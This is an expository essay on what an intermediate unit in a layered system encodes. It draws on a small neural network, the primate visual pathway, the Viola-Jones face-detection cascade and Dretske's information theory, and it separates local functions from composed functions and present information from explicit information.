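# What an intermediate unit encodes in a layered information-processing system

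## Layers, units and three meanings of "encodes"

A layered information-processing system passes its input through a series of stages, each of which works on the previous stage's output. Artificial neural networks have this form, and the primate visual system and classifiers built from successive tests roughly follow it. People who study such systems often report that an intermediate unit, such as a single neuron, encodes an edge, a dog's head or a part of speech. "Encodes" can mean at least three different things, and the same neuron may encode something in one sense but not in another.

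### A small network

*Feedforward Neural Networks*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook of artificial intelligence, contains an example small enough to check by hand. The network receives three inputs, x, y and z, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false). It should return y if x is true, and z if x is false. Between input and output stand two intermediate units. Each forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

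h1 = max(0, x + y − 1)

h2 = max(0, −x + z)

So h1 is 1 when x and y are both true, and 0 otherwise; h2 is 1 when x is false and z is true, and 0 otherwise. The output unit computes −5 + 10·h1 + 10·h2 and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the sum. The result is about 0.993 if either intermediate unit is 1 and about 0.007 if both are 0.

The textbook uses "unit" for one component of a layer's output. The word can also cover directions in a layer's joint activity and features that a second algorithm has learned from that activity, since researchers attribute content to these too. Stages that feed into a unit are upstream of it, and stages that it feeds into are downstream.

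The general notation is short. Let h_0 = x be the input and h_k the activity of layer k. Then

h_k = f_k(h_(k−1))

where f_k is the local function, the rule by which layer k turns its immediate inputs into its own activity. For a single unit this is usually a weighted sum followed by a threshold or some other nonlinear step. Substituting each layer into the next gives the composed function, which runs from the original input to the same activity:

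h_k = f_k(f_(k−1)(… f_1(x) …))

The two functions are the same in the first layer but differ in later layers, as in the output unit of the small network. Its local function is an "or", since it is on if h1 or h2 is on, while its composed function is "if x then y else z". The unit's own weights do not express a conditional. If h1 and h2 came from some other source, the unit would return the "or" of whatever they stood for. An observer who records only x, y, z and the output will say that the unit encodes the conditional, one who inspects the weights will say that it encodes a disjunction, and both will be describing a real function of the unit.

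Poole and Mackworth also trained a network of the same shape on examples of the task. Its answers were right to within 1 per cent, but its intermediate units were quite different. The learned h1 is positive except when x is false and z is true, the condition that the hand-built h1 signalled by being active. Other training runs can produce different weights again. Correct outputs therefore do not establish what the middle of a network contains.

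The primate visual pathway fits the scheme fairly well. About 100 million photoreceptors feed about 1 million retinal ganglion cells, whose signals pass through a relay, the lateral geniculate nucleus, and then through the cortical areas V1, V2, V4 and IT (the inferior temporal cortex). DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, treat each of these areas as a new representation of the same image, with the cortex taking about 20 milliseconds per stage. A strict chain is an idealisation, because later areas also send signals back. *Differential destinations, dynamics, and functions of high- and low-order features* reports that an object's category could be decoded from the superficial and deep layers of the part of V1 that serves the centre of gaze, but not from its middle layer, where input from the eye arrives. The paper concluded that the category information had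 come down from higher areas. The formula h_k = f_k(h_(k−1)) best describes the first fast sweep. According to DiCarlo and Cox, the earliest responses in IT, about 125 milliseconds after an image appears, already support recognition, which leaves little time for a round trip to V1.

A staged classifier needs a different adjustment. The face detector in *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) runs a chain of classifiers over each region of an image. Each stage either discards the region or passes it to the next stage, so most of the computation goes to promising regions. Every stage examines the region afresh, so h_k has to include both the region and the fact that no stage has rejected it yet. The third stage's local function is then its own test, and its composed function is the conjunction of all three tests.

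### Vehicle and content

Before asking whether a unit encodes something, we need to distinguish what does the encoding, which philosophers call the vehicle, from what is encoded, which they call the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content. In the hand-built network, the vehicle is the activity of h1, and the content, on the obvious reading, is that x and y are both true.

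Research on the inner workings of AI models often uses the word "feature" for both a property of the input and the part of the network that represents it. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) write that "features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network, but they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which places features in the picture. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for properties of the input, yet in places they call features directions in activation space. The confusion matters because it hides the difference between two questions, which are what a model represents (dogs, say, or merely fluffy things) and which part of the model represents it. A researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other.

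The essay defines content as something external to the model. This is a little narrow, because the content of a unit deep inside a system may concern another internal state. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) allows for this, and also for contents that are abstract or do not exist, such as an imagined unicorn.

### Information, format and use

Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, do not agree on a single definition of representation, so their review sorts the existing definitions. They consider whether an internal state carries information about something, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it has a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. They use these four aspects to define three levels at which people speak of representation.

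Level 1 requires only information. A state represents whatever it statistically depends on, provided the dependence is not spurious, so any non-constant function of some data represents that data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Much of machine learning uses this notion without trouble, but it is too broad to give a unit one definite content. A V1 cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so at Level 1 it represents all three. Level 1 also does not allow for error. If a cell responds to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, it represents "face or socket", so none of its responses can count as a mistake.

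At Level 2, the information must be useful or in a format from which some later stage could feasibly extract it, and usually both. The standard test of format is whether a linear decoder, i.e. a weighted sum with a threshold, can recover the property. Usefulness and format are independent. The texture of a maze's walls, for example, may be easy to read from a rat's neural activity but not help the rat find food. Baker and colleagues also cite an artificial vision network trained only to name objects, in which a linear decoder can recover an object's pose from the intermediate layers but not from the input or output layer. Whether pose counts as represented depends on how broadly one defines the network's task. The format test also depends on the researcher's choices, because the usable information in a layer (how much a given class of readouts can learn from it) varies with the class chosen.

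Level 3 requires that later stages actually use the information. It concerns a unit's projective field (the effects of its activity on later stages) more than its receptive field (the inputs that change its activity). Neuroscientists accept that the cortical area MT represents motion largely because interfering with MT changes a monkey's judgements about which way a field of dots is moving. Other areas may carry the same information in an equally convenient form, but if interfering with them does not change the judgements, they do not represent motion at Level 3. Showing that a unit has a causal role still does not settle what it represents. Researchers have known for decades that cells in a frog's optic tectum respond to small dark moving spots and drive the strike at prey, but they still dispute whether the content is "frog food" or "small moving object".

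Baker and colleagues insist that no level is better than another, as each serves its own kind of research. That seems right as a description of scientific practice, but it doesn't justify treating a finding at one level as a finding at another. This mistake is common. For example, when a study shows that neural responses correlate with a stimulus, readers assume that later areas use the correlation. At a conference in 2024, the group asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representation and at which level they published. Some thought at a higher level than they published at, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was informal, but it suggests that researchers often mean more by "encodes" than their data can support.

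### What the retina encodes

Take the signals that leave the eye, and ask whether they encode the identity of the object in view.

At Level 1 they do. Every later visual area depends on these signals, and processing cannot create information about the image that they lack. *Reconstruction of natural images from responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (Brackbill, Rhoades and colleagues, 2020) provides direct evidence of how much they contain. The researchers recorded from nearly complete populations of two types of ganglion cell in macaque retinas while showing photographs, then rebuilt each photograph as a weighted sum of the cells' spike counts. Over 2,250 images, the reconstructions correlated with the originals at 0.76 on average, preserving large structures but losing fine detail. However, under heavy occlusion or from an extreme angle, two objects can cast the same retinal image,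 and no decoder could then tell them apart without prior assumptions.

At Level 2 the answer is usually no. DiCarlo and Cox consider all the patterns of ganglion-cell activity that one face can cause as its position, size, pose and lighting change. These patterns form a curved surface in a space with a million dimensions, one for each cell. The surfaces for two faces do not cross, but they lie against each other like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, so a linear decoder, which can only make a flat cut, cannot separate them. Linear classifiers could identify an object's category from about 200 recorded neurons in IT despite changes in position and size, but they failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size. Nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better on IT, so the difference lies in the format of the activity, not the strength of the decoder. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and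 Rust (2012), in *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, conclude that the visual pathway reformats information about identity until a decoder can read it with simple weighted sums.

Brackbill and colleagues' decoder was also linear, and it succeeded because its target was the pattern of light. The retina's output is in a usable format for brightness at a point but a poor one for identity. Further along, the boundary is less sharp. In *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*, a linear decoder using groups of neurons early in a monkey's visual cortex could to some extent tell animate from inanimate things, and large from small. A stronger decoder can extract identity even from retinal signals, and Baker and colleagues point out that the brain of the retina's owner is such a decoder. They compare the retina's signals to an encrypted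 file, which represents its contents for whoever holds the key.

Appealing to that particular brain already moves the question towards Level 3, which the signals clearly meet because the brain uses them. In *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025), surgeons placed a light-driven implant under the retinas of 38 patients who had lost central vision. Of the 32 whom researchers could test after a year, 26 saw measurably better with the device. Signals introduced at the retina therefore change what a person sees. But the same signals also guide reaching, balance and reading, and nothing about their causal role shows that they stand for object identity in particular.

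A parallel scheme helps to explain why calling the retina an encoder of objects sounds wrong even so. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, hold that scientists look for four things before they say that a response r represents a feature s. The response should be sensitive to the feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional downstream. They define

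sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

where H is the uncertainty about a variable and I(s;r) is how much knowing r reduces the uncertainty about s. For object identity, the retina's output scores high on sensitivity, since an ideal observer could usually work out the object. It scores low on specificity, because most of the variation in ganglion-cell activity comes from position, lighting and background. It is not invariant to these things at all. A cell in IT that responds to one face across many views is a much better candidate on both counts, though by itself it may carry less information about the image.

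### Probes, ablation and patching

Most of the evidence about intermediate units in artificial networks comes from three kinds of experiment.

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from a layer's activity. If it predicts well on new inputs, a readout of that kind can recover the property from the layer. This is evidence at Level 2, but not at any higher level.

Ablation removes a unit's activity to see what changes downstream. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers typically do this by setting the activity to zero or to its average over the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a refinement called amnesic probing, in which the researcher removes only the information about a property that a probe has found.

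Patching replaces a unit's activity during one run with its activity from a run on another input. If the output shifts towards the other input's output, the substituted activity was enough, in that setting, to cause the shift.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that the result of an intervention depends on the replacement value, the measure of change and the baseline for comparison. It also cites work by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that patching can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that the network does not normally use for the feature in question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is therefore too strong in crediting patching with "definitive causal claims".

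Even when all three methods agree, they don't show how much of what a unit's activity implies was computed by the unit itself and how much earlier units had already computed. Suppose the output unit of the small network fed a further layer. A probe would recover "if x then y else z" from the unit, and ablation and patching would confirm that later stages rely on it, but the unit itself only computes an "or". The other question is what happens to intermediate content when a system takes fewer steps. To find out whether x, y and z are all true, a network can first compute "x and y" and then combine the result with z, or it can compute max(0, x + y + z − 2) in a single unit. Both networks give the same answers, but the shorter one has no unit for "x and y".

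## What a unit decides and what its inputs have already decided

### Eight objects and three units

Suppose a system receives one of eight equally likely objects: a dog, a cat, a horse, a frog, a plastic toy dog that barks, a bell, a drum or a lamp. Unit A fires for the four animals, and unit S fires for anything that barks. Both feed unit B, which fires when A and S fire together.

| Object | A | S | B |
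|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | on | on | on |
| Cat, horse, frog | on | off | off |
| Toy dog | off | on | off |
| Bell, drum, lamp | off | off | off |

B fires only for the dog, so its composed function is to detect dogs. Its local function is max(0, A + S − 1), the same threshold sum that h1 computed in the small network. This amounts to "both inputs on", and nothing in B's weights is specific to animals or barking.

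We can put numbers on the difference. A signal that narrows N equally likely possibilities to n carries log2(N/n) bits of information. B's firing narrows eight objects to one, which is 3 bits. But A's firing had already narrowed eight objects to four, and B's firing only has to narrow four to one:

log2(8/1) = log2(8/4) + log2(4/1)

3 bits = 1 bit + 2 bits

The 1 bit is inherited content. B's firing implies that the object is an animal only because A's firing already implies it. B's firing adds the other 2 bits to A's, but these come from S, whose firing narrows eight objects to two. B receives information about the objects only through A and S, so its firing gives no new information to an observer of both inputs. B combines their two results in one signal.

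The contributions add up neatly because A fires for half of all the objects and also for half of the ones that bark. A therefore contributes 1 bit and S contributes 2, whichever we count first. If we take the toy dog off the list, S fires only for the dog. B's firing then still adds 2 bits to A's but nothing to S's. How much of a unit's content is inherited therefore depends on which upstream units we compare it with and on what else the system might have received.

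B's silence is much less informative than its firing. It provides only about 0.2 bits, because it rules out the dog but leaves seven other objects. Averaged over all eight objects, B carries about 0.5 bits, while A and S together carry about 1.8. So although B has the most specific response, it carries less information on average than its inputs do.

### Nested information and the speedometer

The philosopher Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives a definition that explains how inherited content gets into a signal. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

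P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. By this definition a signal carries many pieces of information at once. Anything that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and Dretske says that the one is nested in the other. In the same way, B's firing carries the information that the object is a dog and, nested in that, the information that it is an animal.

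Dretske also accepts what he calls the xerox principle, by which information passes down a chain of signals. If the sound in my ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Similarly, B's firing carries the information that A is firing, and A's firing carries the information that an animal is present, so B's firing carries the information that an animal is present. This reasoning requires A to be active whenever B is, but in a trained network a general feature can be inactive when a more specific one fires.

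Nesting concerns what a unit's firing implies, which can differ from what the unit responds to. Dretske considers a child learning the concept of water. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so every signal that carries the information "water" also carries the information "oxygen". We can test whether the child has learned to respond to oxygen by presenting rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. The same test works on B. Its firing implies "animal", but it does not fire for the cat, the horse or the frog, so it is not an animal detector.

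Nested information also depends on which objects can occur. If we add a seal to the list, B will fire for it, because seals bark. B's firing will then carry the information that the object is a barking animal, but no longer that it is a dog, even though neither B nor its inputs have changed. "Dog" was a correct description only because the list contained no other barking animal. Dretske requires that the dependence between signal and source follow from a lawful regularity, and by that standard "barking animal" was the safer description even before we added the seal.

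Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, uses "digital" and "analog" in an unusual way to sort the pieces of information in one signal. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about s, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and the size and colour of the cup. A's firing carries "animal" in digital form, while B's firing carries "dog" in digital form and "animal" in analog form.

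Dretske's main example is a car's speedometer. The car can travel at any of 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, and the pointer registers each of them, so its position carries about 6.6 bits. The pointer feeds a converter that sounds one of four tones to tell a novice driver which gear to use. Tone 1 covers speeds from 0 to 14, tone 2 from 15 to 24, tone 3 from 25 to 49, and tone 4 from 50 to 99. At 43 mph the driver hears tone 3, which narrows 100 speeds to 25 and so carries 2 bits. The tone carries in digital form the information that the speed is between 25 and 49. The pointer carries the same information in analog form, as part of the more specific information that the speed is 43.

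The converter discards more than 4 bits, and Dretske argues that this loss makes the tone a classification. A device that passed on everything it received would respond differently to 32 and 43 mph, so it would not treat them as instances of one thing. This seems right, and it means that a unit like the converter can be said to decide which differences in its input affect its output. The converter determines which differences between pointer positions change the tone, but it doesn't measure speed or add anything to what the pointer registered. B likewise determines which differences between its two inputs affect its output. The inputs distinguish the four groups of objects in the table's rows, and B reduces these to two by treating the cat, the toy dog and the lamp alike.

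The local function can also change while the input stays the same. A child who cannot yet recognise a daffodil can learn to do so. The child's eyes may already take in more detail than a short-sighted teacher's, but the child lacks a way of grouping that detail. Dretske's converter, by contrast, cannot learn to sound a tone for speeds between 30 and 35 mph, although the pointer registers them.

The term k in Dretske's definition lets us separate the inherited part of a unit's content from the rest. In his example, a chess player hears that an opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If the player already knows that the opponent's own pieces occupy all but one of the other squares the knight could have reached, the message carries the information that the knight is on the remaining one. Someone without that knowledge learns much less from the same message. If we let k stand for what the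 upstream stages have decided, we can ask what a unit's activity adds to it. If k is "A is firing", B's firing adds 2 bits. For a staged classifier, k is "every earlier stage has passed this input".

### A verdict that depends on earlier stages

*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) shows how much the earlier stages of a working system can affect the task left to later ones. It describes a detector that examines small square windows of an image one by one, using a cascade of 38 stages. The first stage makes two simple brightness comparisons, keeps nearly all faces and discards about half of the other windows. Viola and Jones trained it on faces and on random windows from images without faces. They trained each later stage on faces and on up to 6,000 non-faces that the earlier stages had wrongly let through. Late stages therefore have a harder task than early ones, and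 at any given detection rate they make more false detections.

For this reason, Viola and Jones define each stage's rates on the examples that reach it. The rates of the whole chain are then products:

D = d1 × d2 × … × dK

F = f1 × f2 × … × fK

where d_i is the share of faces that stage i keeps, and f_i is the share of non-faces that it keeps. In their example of a design target, each of ten stages keeps 99 per cent of faces and 30 per cent of non-faces. The chain as a whole then keeps 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, of the faces and 0.30^10, or about 6 in a million, of the non-faces.

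One of their test sets had 507 faces among 75 million windows. Applying these rates to those counts gives the figures below, which illustrate the ten-stage design and are not results of the finished detector.

| Stages passed | Faces left | Non-faces left | Chance that a surviving window is a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 507 | 75,000,000 | 1 in 148,000 |
| 1 | 502 | 22,500,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 5 | 482 | 182,000 | 1 in 379 |
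| 9 | 463 | 1,476 | 24% |
| 10 | 459 | 443 | 51% |

When the tenth stage passes a window, there is a 51 per cent chance that the window contains a face. Most of the information behind that figure comes from the first nine stages, which raise the chance from 1 in 148,000 to 24 per cent, a gain of about 15.1 bits. The tenth stage then raises it to 51 per cent, a gain of about 1.1 bits.

Suppose we now remove the first nine stages and run the tenth on all 75 million windows. Even if it still passed 99 per cent of faces and 30 per cent of non-faces, only about 1 in 45,000 of the windows it passed would contain a face. We also have no reason to expect those rates to hold. The tenth stage was trained only on non-faces that resembled faces closely enough to pass the first nine, so its examples didn't include a patch of sky or a brick wall, and it may or may not reject them. It learned to tell faces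 from the non-faces that earlier stages mistake for faces. When those stages are in place, it receives no other non-faces, so this works as well as telling faces from everything else.

The tenth stage and B get their inherited content differently. B gets everything through its two input lines and could not run without them. A stage in the cascade works directly on the image, so its local function is already a test on brightness patterns, and the earlier stages affect only which windows it receives. Without the earlier stages, it would still classify windows, but its results would lose most of their meaning, and nothing in its output would show this.

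In a smaller experiment, Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten classifiers, each with 20 features, against a single classifier with 200. Accuracy was about the same, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster. However, they trained the single classifier on all the examples used for the stages, and they point out that suitable non-faces might have been hard to find without the cascade.

The cascade also raises a problem for Dretske's definition, which requires a conditional probability of exactly 1. In the example, a window that passes all ten stages is a face only about half the time, so by the definition its passing does not carry the information that it is a face. *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book by the philosopher Suppes, calls the requirement a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. Dretske defends it by arguing that any lower threshold would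 break the xerox principle. If the threshold were 0.9, for example, two links that are each right with probability 0.91 would both meet it, but the chain as a whole might not. Both points seem correct. Real units are noisy, so the definition rarely applies to them and is of little use in describing them. But with a lower threshold, inheritance becomes a matter of degree, and B's firing implies "animal" only as reliably as A's firing does.

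### The typist's thumb

So far the upstream stages have stayed the same. Pitkow and Meister's *Neural Computation in Sensory Systems* describes a case in which they change. A typist is copying a handwritten page. The eye can take in about a billion bits per second, while the fingers put out about 20 (100 words per minute, with six letters per word and two bits per letter). The right thumb moves only to type a space, so a motor neuron that drives it fires only for images of the gap between two words, whatever the handwriting, ink or light. After work the typist rides home on a bicycle and uses the same thumb to ring the bell. The same neuron now detects pedestrians, because the stages upstream of it have changed.

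Pitkow and Meister conclude that the brain can make a single neuron perfectly selective for an abstract feature of the scene, and that the mapping from scene to neuron can change with the task. Their example is a thought experiment about ordinary behaviour, not a recording, and "perfectly" is an idealisation, but it makes the neuron's local function easy to separate from its composed function. The local function is to sum the currents that reach the neuron and fire when the total is high enough. We have no reason to think this changes between the desk and the street, although the composed function, which maps the scene to the neuron's response, changes completely.

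The argument that the example supports has four premises.

1. A unit's content is what its activity indicates about the source.
2. What its activity indicates depends on which of the possible inputs make it active.
3. The composed function determines which inputs those are.
4. The composed function includes every upstream stage, so a change upstream can alter it while the unit's local function stays the same.

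It follows that a unit can change its content without changing itself.

We can check the fourth premise with the eight objects. If we replace A with a unit that fires for manufactured things (the toy dog, the bell, the drum and the lamp), B fires for the toy dog alone. B's firing still carries 3 bits and its weights are the same, but its firing now indicates a toy instead of a dog. *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (Egan, 1992) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Martin Davies that makes a similar point about a larger component. The "visex" is a part of the visual system that works out the layout of surfaces from the differences between the two eyes' images. The "audex" is a physically identical part of another creature's auditory system that works out properties of sounds. If a surgeon swapped them, both creatures would function as before.

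Dhruv and Carandini (2014), in *Cascaded Effects of Spatial Adaptation in the Early Visual System*, showed mice vertical bars at six to nine positions on a screen. In some sequences, one position was two to three times as likely as the others. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay before V1, neurons tuned to the frequent position responded less and neurons tuned to distant positions responded more, but their preferred positions stayed the same on average. In V1, preferred positions moved away from the frequent one by up to about 3.5 degrees, or a sixth of the width of a typical V1 tuning curve. A model in which V1 neurons add up their inputs from the relay with fixed weights accounted for about 98 per cent of the variance in the V1 responses. On this account, adaptation shifted the composed function of the V1 neurons without changing their local function.

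The fixed weights come from a model, not from measurements of synapses, and the recordings from the two areas come from different animals. However, *Spatial specificity and inheritance of adaptation in human visual cortex* supports the same conclusion. It reports that adaptation to orientation or direction of motion in V1 can cause selective changes in later areas, including V4, which is not strongly selective for either. Adaptation did not change the relation between activity in V1 and activity in the later areas.

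The weakest premise is the first. One could say that the V1 neuron still stands for the old position and that its signal is wrong for a while. Dretske himself takes this view of beliefs. A child who has learned the word "bird" and calls an aeroplane a bird has misrepresented it, because the internal state that prompted the word acquired, through learning, the role of carrying information about birds. If content comes from such a role, a brief upstream change produces errors, and new content requires a lasting change that gives the unit a new role. The typist has practised both typing and cycling, so the thumb neuron could have two contents on either view, but the views disagree about the adapted V1 neuron. The argument is sound for what a unit indicates at a given time. Whether it also holds for content that can be wrong depends on how long the change lasts and how it came about.

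We could also describe the motor neuron by its effects rather than its causes. Its firing would then mean "move the thumb" both at the desk and on the bicycle, so its content would not have changed. This is compatible with the argument, which concerns only what we can infer about the scene from the firing.

### Whether local content is empty

If the composed function determines content, the local function may seem to have none. We can't connect "both inputs on" to dogs until we add that one input stands for animals and the other for barking, and both labels come from upstream.

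One answer is that the local function has mathematical content. Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, gives the example of a filter in David Marr's theory of early vision, which takes in light intensities and computes how sharply they change across the image. The filter would compute the same function in an auditory system, or in a world where light behaved differently, so Egan calls the mathematical description "environment neutral". Another example is a theory of reaching in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor who knows where the ship and a buried treasure are relative to port can find the course to the treasure by the same subtraction. On this view, "both inputs on" is informative in the same way as "subtracts two vectors", because it describes how the unit will behave wherever we put it.

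Egan goes further and treats content about the world as an informal gloss on the real explanation. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* claims that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. Heemskerk (2025), however, argues in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* that content contributes to the explanation in at least some studies, even by Egan's strict criteria. The distinction between local and composed functions does not depend on who is right, because it requires only that we can describe the local function without mentioning animals or barking.

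Even that has been doubted. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, points out that a physical gate can be an "and" or an "or" depending on which voltage we count as "true". For example, if we count firing as "true", B computes "and", since it fires only when both inputs fire. If we count silence as "true", it computes "or", since it is silent when at least one input is silent. We can't choose between these descriptions from the weights alone.

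The second example in Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* involves two gates whose inputs and outputs range from 0 to 10 volts. If any voltage above 5 counts as 1, one gate computes "and" and the other computes "exactly one". If any voltage above 2.5 counts as 1, both compute "or". Shagrir concludes that what the signals stand for helps to determine which function the device computes.

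This is a good objection to the claim that a local function comes with its logical name attached. But a full list of B's outputs for each pair of input levels is the same under every labelling, and it is enough to predict what B will do. Shagrir considers a reply like this and answers that theories of cognition classify a system by the structure behind the task in question, not by everything it physically implements. That may be true of such theories, but someone who wants to know how a unit will behave after a change upstream needs the list, not the name. By Shagrir's own account, only formal features matter, such as which voltages belong to the same class. If a signal stood for round things instead of green ones, the device would still compute the same function. So the local description may need a grouping of levels that comes from outside, but it does not need meanings such as "animal"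 or "barks".

### Whether the composed function is enough

The opposite objection is that the local function is unnecessary. Later stages receive only B's activity, so if a single unit did the work of A, S and B and fired for the same objects, nothing downstream would change. Dretske's definition of information likewise mentions only the source and the signal, not the steps between them.

This correctly describes what a signal indicates, but it fails as an account of the system. Suppose, for example, that B starts to fire for the toy dog as well as the dog. A may be stuck on, so that B's sum, 1 + S − 1, equals S. Or B may have lost its connection to A and its threshold may have dropped to zero, so that B also follows S. In both cases the composed function is "fires for anything that barks", and no test with the eight objects can distinguish them. But only A needs repair in the first case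 and only B in the second, so replacing A would restore the dog detector only in the first.

The composed function also can't be used to predict what happens when something upstream changes. A map of each V1 neuron's preferred position made before adaptation would have been wrong afterwards. Dhruv and Carandini could explain the new positions because they had a rule for how V1 combines its inputs and could apply it to the relay's altered responses.

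The composed function also doesn't explain how a unit comes to respond as it does. Pitkow and Meister imagine a system with only two receptors, and a neuron that responds only when the pair of intensities falls within a thin, winding region. A first set of units responds to narrow ranges of each receptor's activity. A second set combines these in pairs with "and", so that each unit responds to one small patch of the possible intensity pairs. The final neuron uses "or" to combine the patches that make up the region. Its local function is a plain "or", but its composed function is intricate because of which patches it combines.

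Researchers can estimate both functions in a living brain. They use the receptive field for the composed function and a newer measure, the connective field, for the local function. The connective field describes how activity in one area depends on activity in another. *Studying Cortical Plasticity in Ophthalmic and Neurological Disorders* explains that researchers can predict activity in V2 from activity in V1, even when the person sees nothing. The connective field is a statistical relation between brain scans, so it only approximates the local function. But it can survive the loss of the input on which the composed function depends. *Use of functional magnetic resonance imaging in the evaluation of neural plasticity* describes eight patients who had lost central vision in both eyes to macular degeneration at least a year earlier. The part of the visual cortex that would have received signals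 from the damaged retina still showed orderly, map-like relations with other visual areas.

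## Information that is present and information that is explicit

### Why every unit adds zero bits

B's firing told an observer of both its inputs nothing new, and the same holds for every unit in a layered system, because of a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I is mutual information, Shannon's measure, which also appeared in the definitions of sensitivity and specificity. Let X be a fact about the world, Y the activity of one layer and Z the activity of the next. The next layer can keep the information it receives or lose some of it, but it can't add any. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, consider a network that decides whether a photograph of the savannah shows a lion. The answer is worth at most one bit, and if the pixels don't contain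 that bit, no later layer will.

For a single unit we can say something stronger. Let h be the unit's activity, u the activity of everything that feeds it, and W any property of the world. To someone who already knows u, the number of bits that h provides about W is

I(W;h | u) = H(h | u) − H(h | u, W) = 0 − 0 = 0

H(h | u) is zero because the local function determines h from u. H(h | u, W) is also zero, since knowing W as well cannot add uncertainty. If the unit is noisy, some uncertainty remains in both terms, but they are equal as long as the noise is independent of W given u, so their difference is still zero.

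The derivation is correct, but mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could work out. Such a reader can apply the unit's local function to the unit's inputs, and so never needs the unit. By this measure, no unit encodes anything beyond its inputs. The visual cortex adds nothing to the retina, and a pocket calculator adds nothing to the keys that someone pressed. Because the result is zero for all processing, useful or useless, we can't use it to judge what a unit achieves.

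Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine numbering all possible sentences and replacing each one with its number. The numbers have as much mutual information with any grammatical property as a trained language model's activity does, although nobody could tell a noun from a verb by looking at them. According to Hewitt and colleagues, an earlier paper by Pimentel and others had concluded from the inequality that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues instead conclude that probing should not try to estimate mutual information, which seems the better conclusion. Larkin and Simon made a similar point about diagrams in 1987. As Waszek (2022) explains in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, they held that two representations can contain the same information and still differ in how well they suit a given kind of processing.

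The inequality is still useful as a limit. If one layer no longer distinguishes two objects, a later layer with no other source of information cannot distinguish them either. *Neural Representations Observed* uses the limit to reason back from behaviour to internal states in animals that have to remember a stimulus for a short time. If their later behaviour carries information about the stimulus, some state inside them must have carried at least as much in the meantime.

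### Structure and access

In the late 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists were arguing about whether the mind represents its beliefs and rules explicitly, and they needed to define "explicitly" to settle the question. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, describes the two main definitions. On the structural view, which Steiner attributes to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, a system represents something explicitly if it contains a distinct physical symbol for it, as a page contains a printed word, no matter how easily the system can access that symbol.

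David Kirsh argued for a process view in 1990. In a passage that Steiner quotes, he wrote that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed", retrieved or otherwise put to use. His test was whether a reader can recover the information in constant time, meaning a time that does not grow with the size of what the reader has to examine. By this test, a shopping list is explicit about whether milk is the first item, because we need to look at only one item however long the list is, but it is not explicit about whether milk is anywhere on the list if we have to read down from the top.

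Hadley (1995), in *The “explicit-implicit” distinction*, argued that Kirsh had not shown that our ordinary intuitions about the explicit and the implicit are inconsistent, as Kirsh had claimed. Hadley also argued that the constant-time test is far too strict. Longer sentences generally take longer to process, so under this test almost no sentence of a natural language would state its meaning explicitly. That is a serious problem for an account of explicitness, because a plain written statement is the standard example of explicit information.

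If information counts as explicit whenever it can be extracted in constant time, the test is too permissive for layered networks. A feedforward network of fixed size takes the same number of steps on every input, so anything it computes can be extracted from its input in constant time. The retina's signals would then make an object's identity explicit, provided that the first sweep through the cortex is enough to recognise it. The test therefore needs a limit on the number of steps, and the obvious limit is the single step from one layer to the next.

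Steiner objects mainly that the process view confuses what a system could access with what it is accessing now. Knowledge stored in the strengths of connections may be easy to use, so it counts as explicit on the process view even when it is not being used. This is a fair objection about stored knowledge, but it hardly affects units, since their activity is happening at the time. Steiner would still require a distinct vehicle but allow it to share neurons with other vehicles, as long as no two vehicles active at the same time consist of exactly the same neurons. Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, also take an intermediate position, keeping a structural requirement but treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

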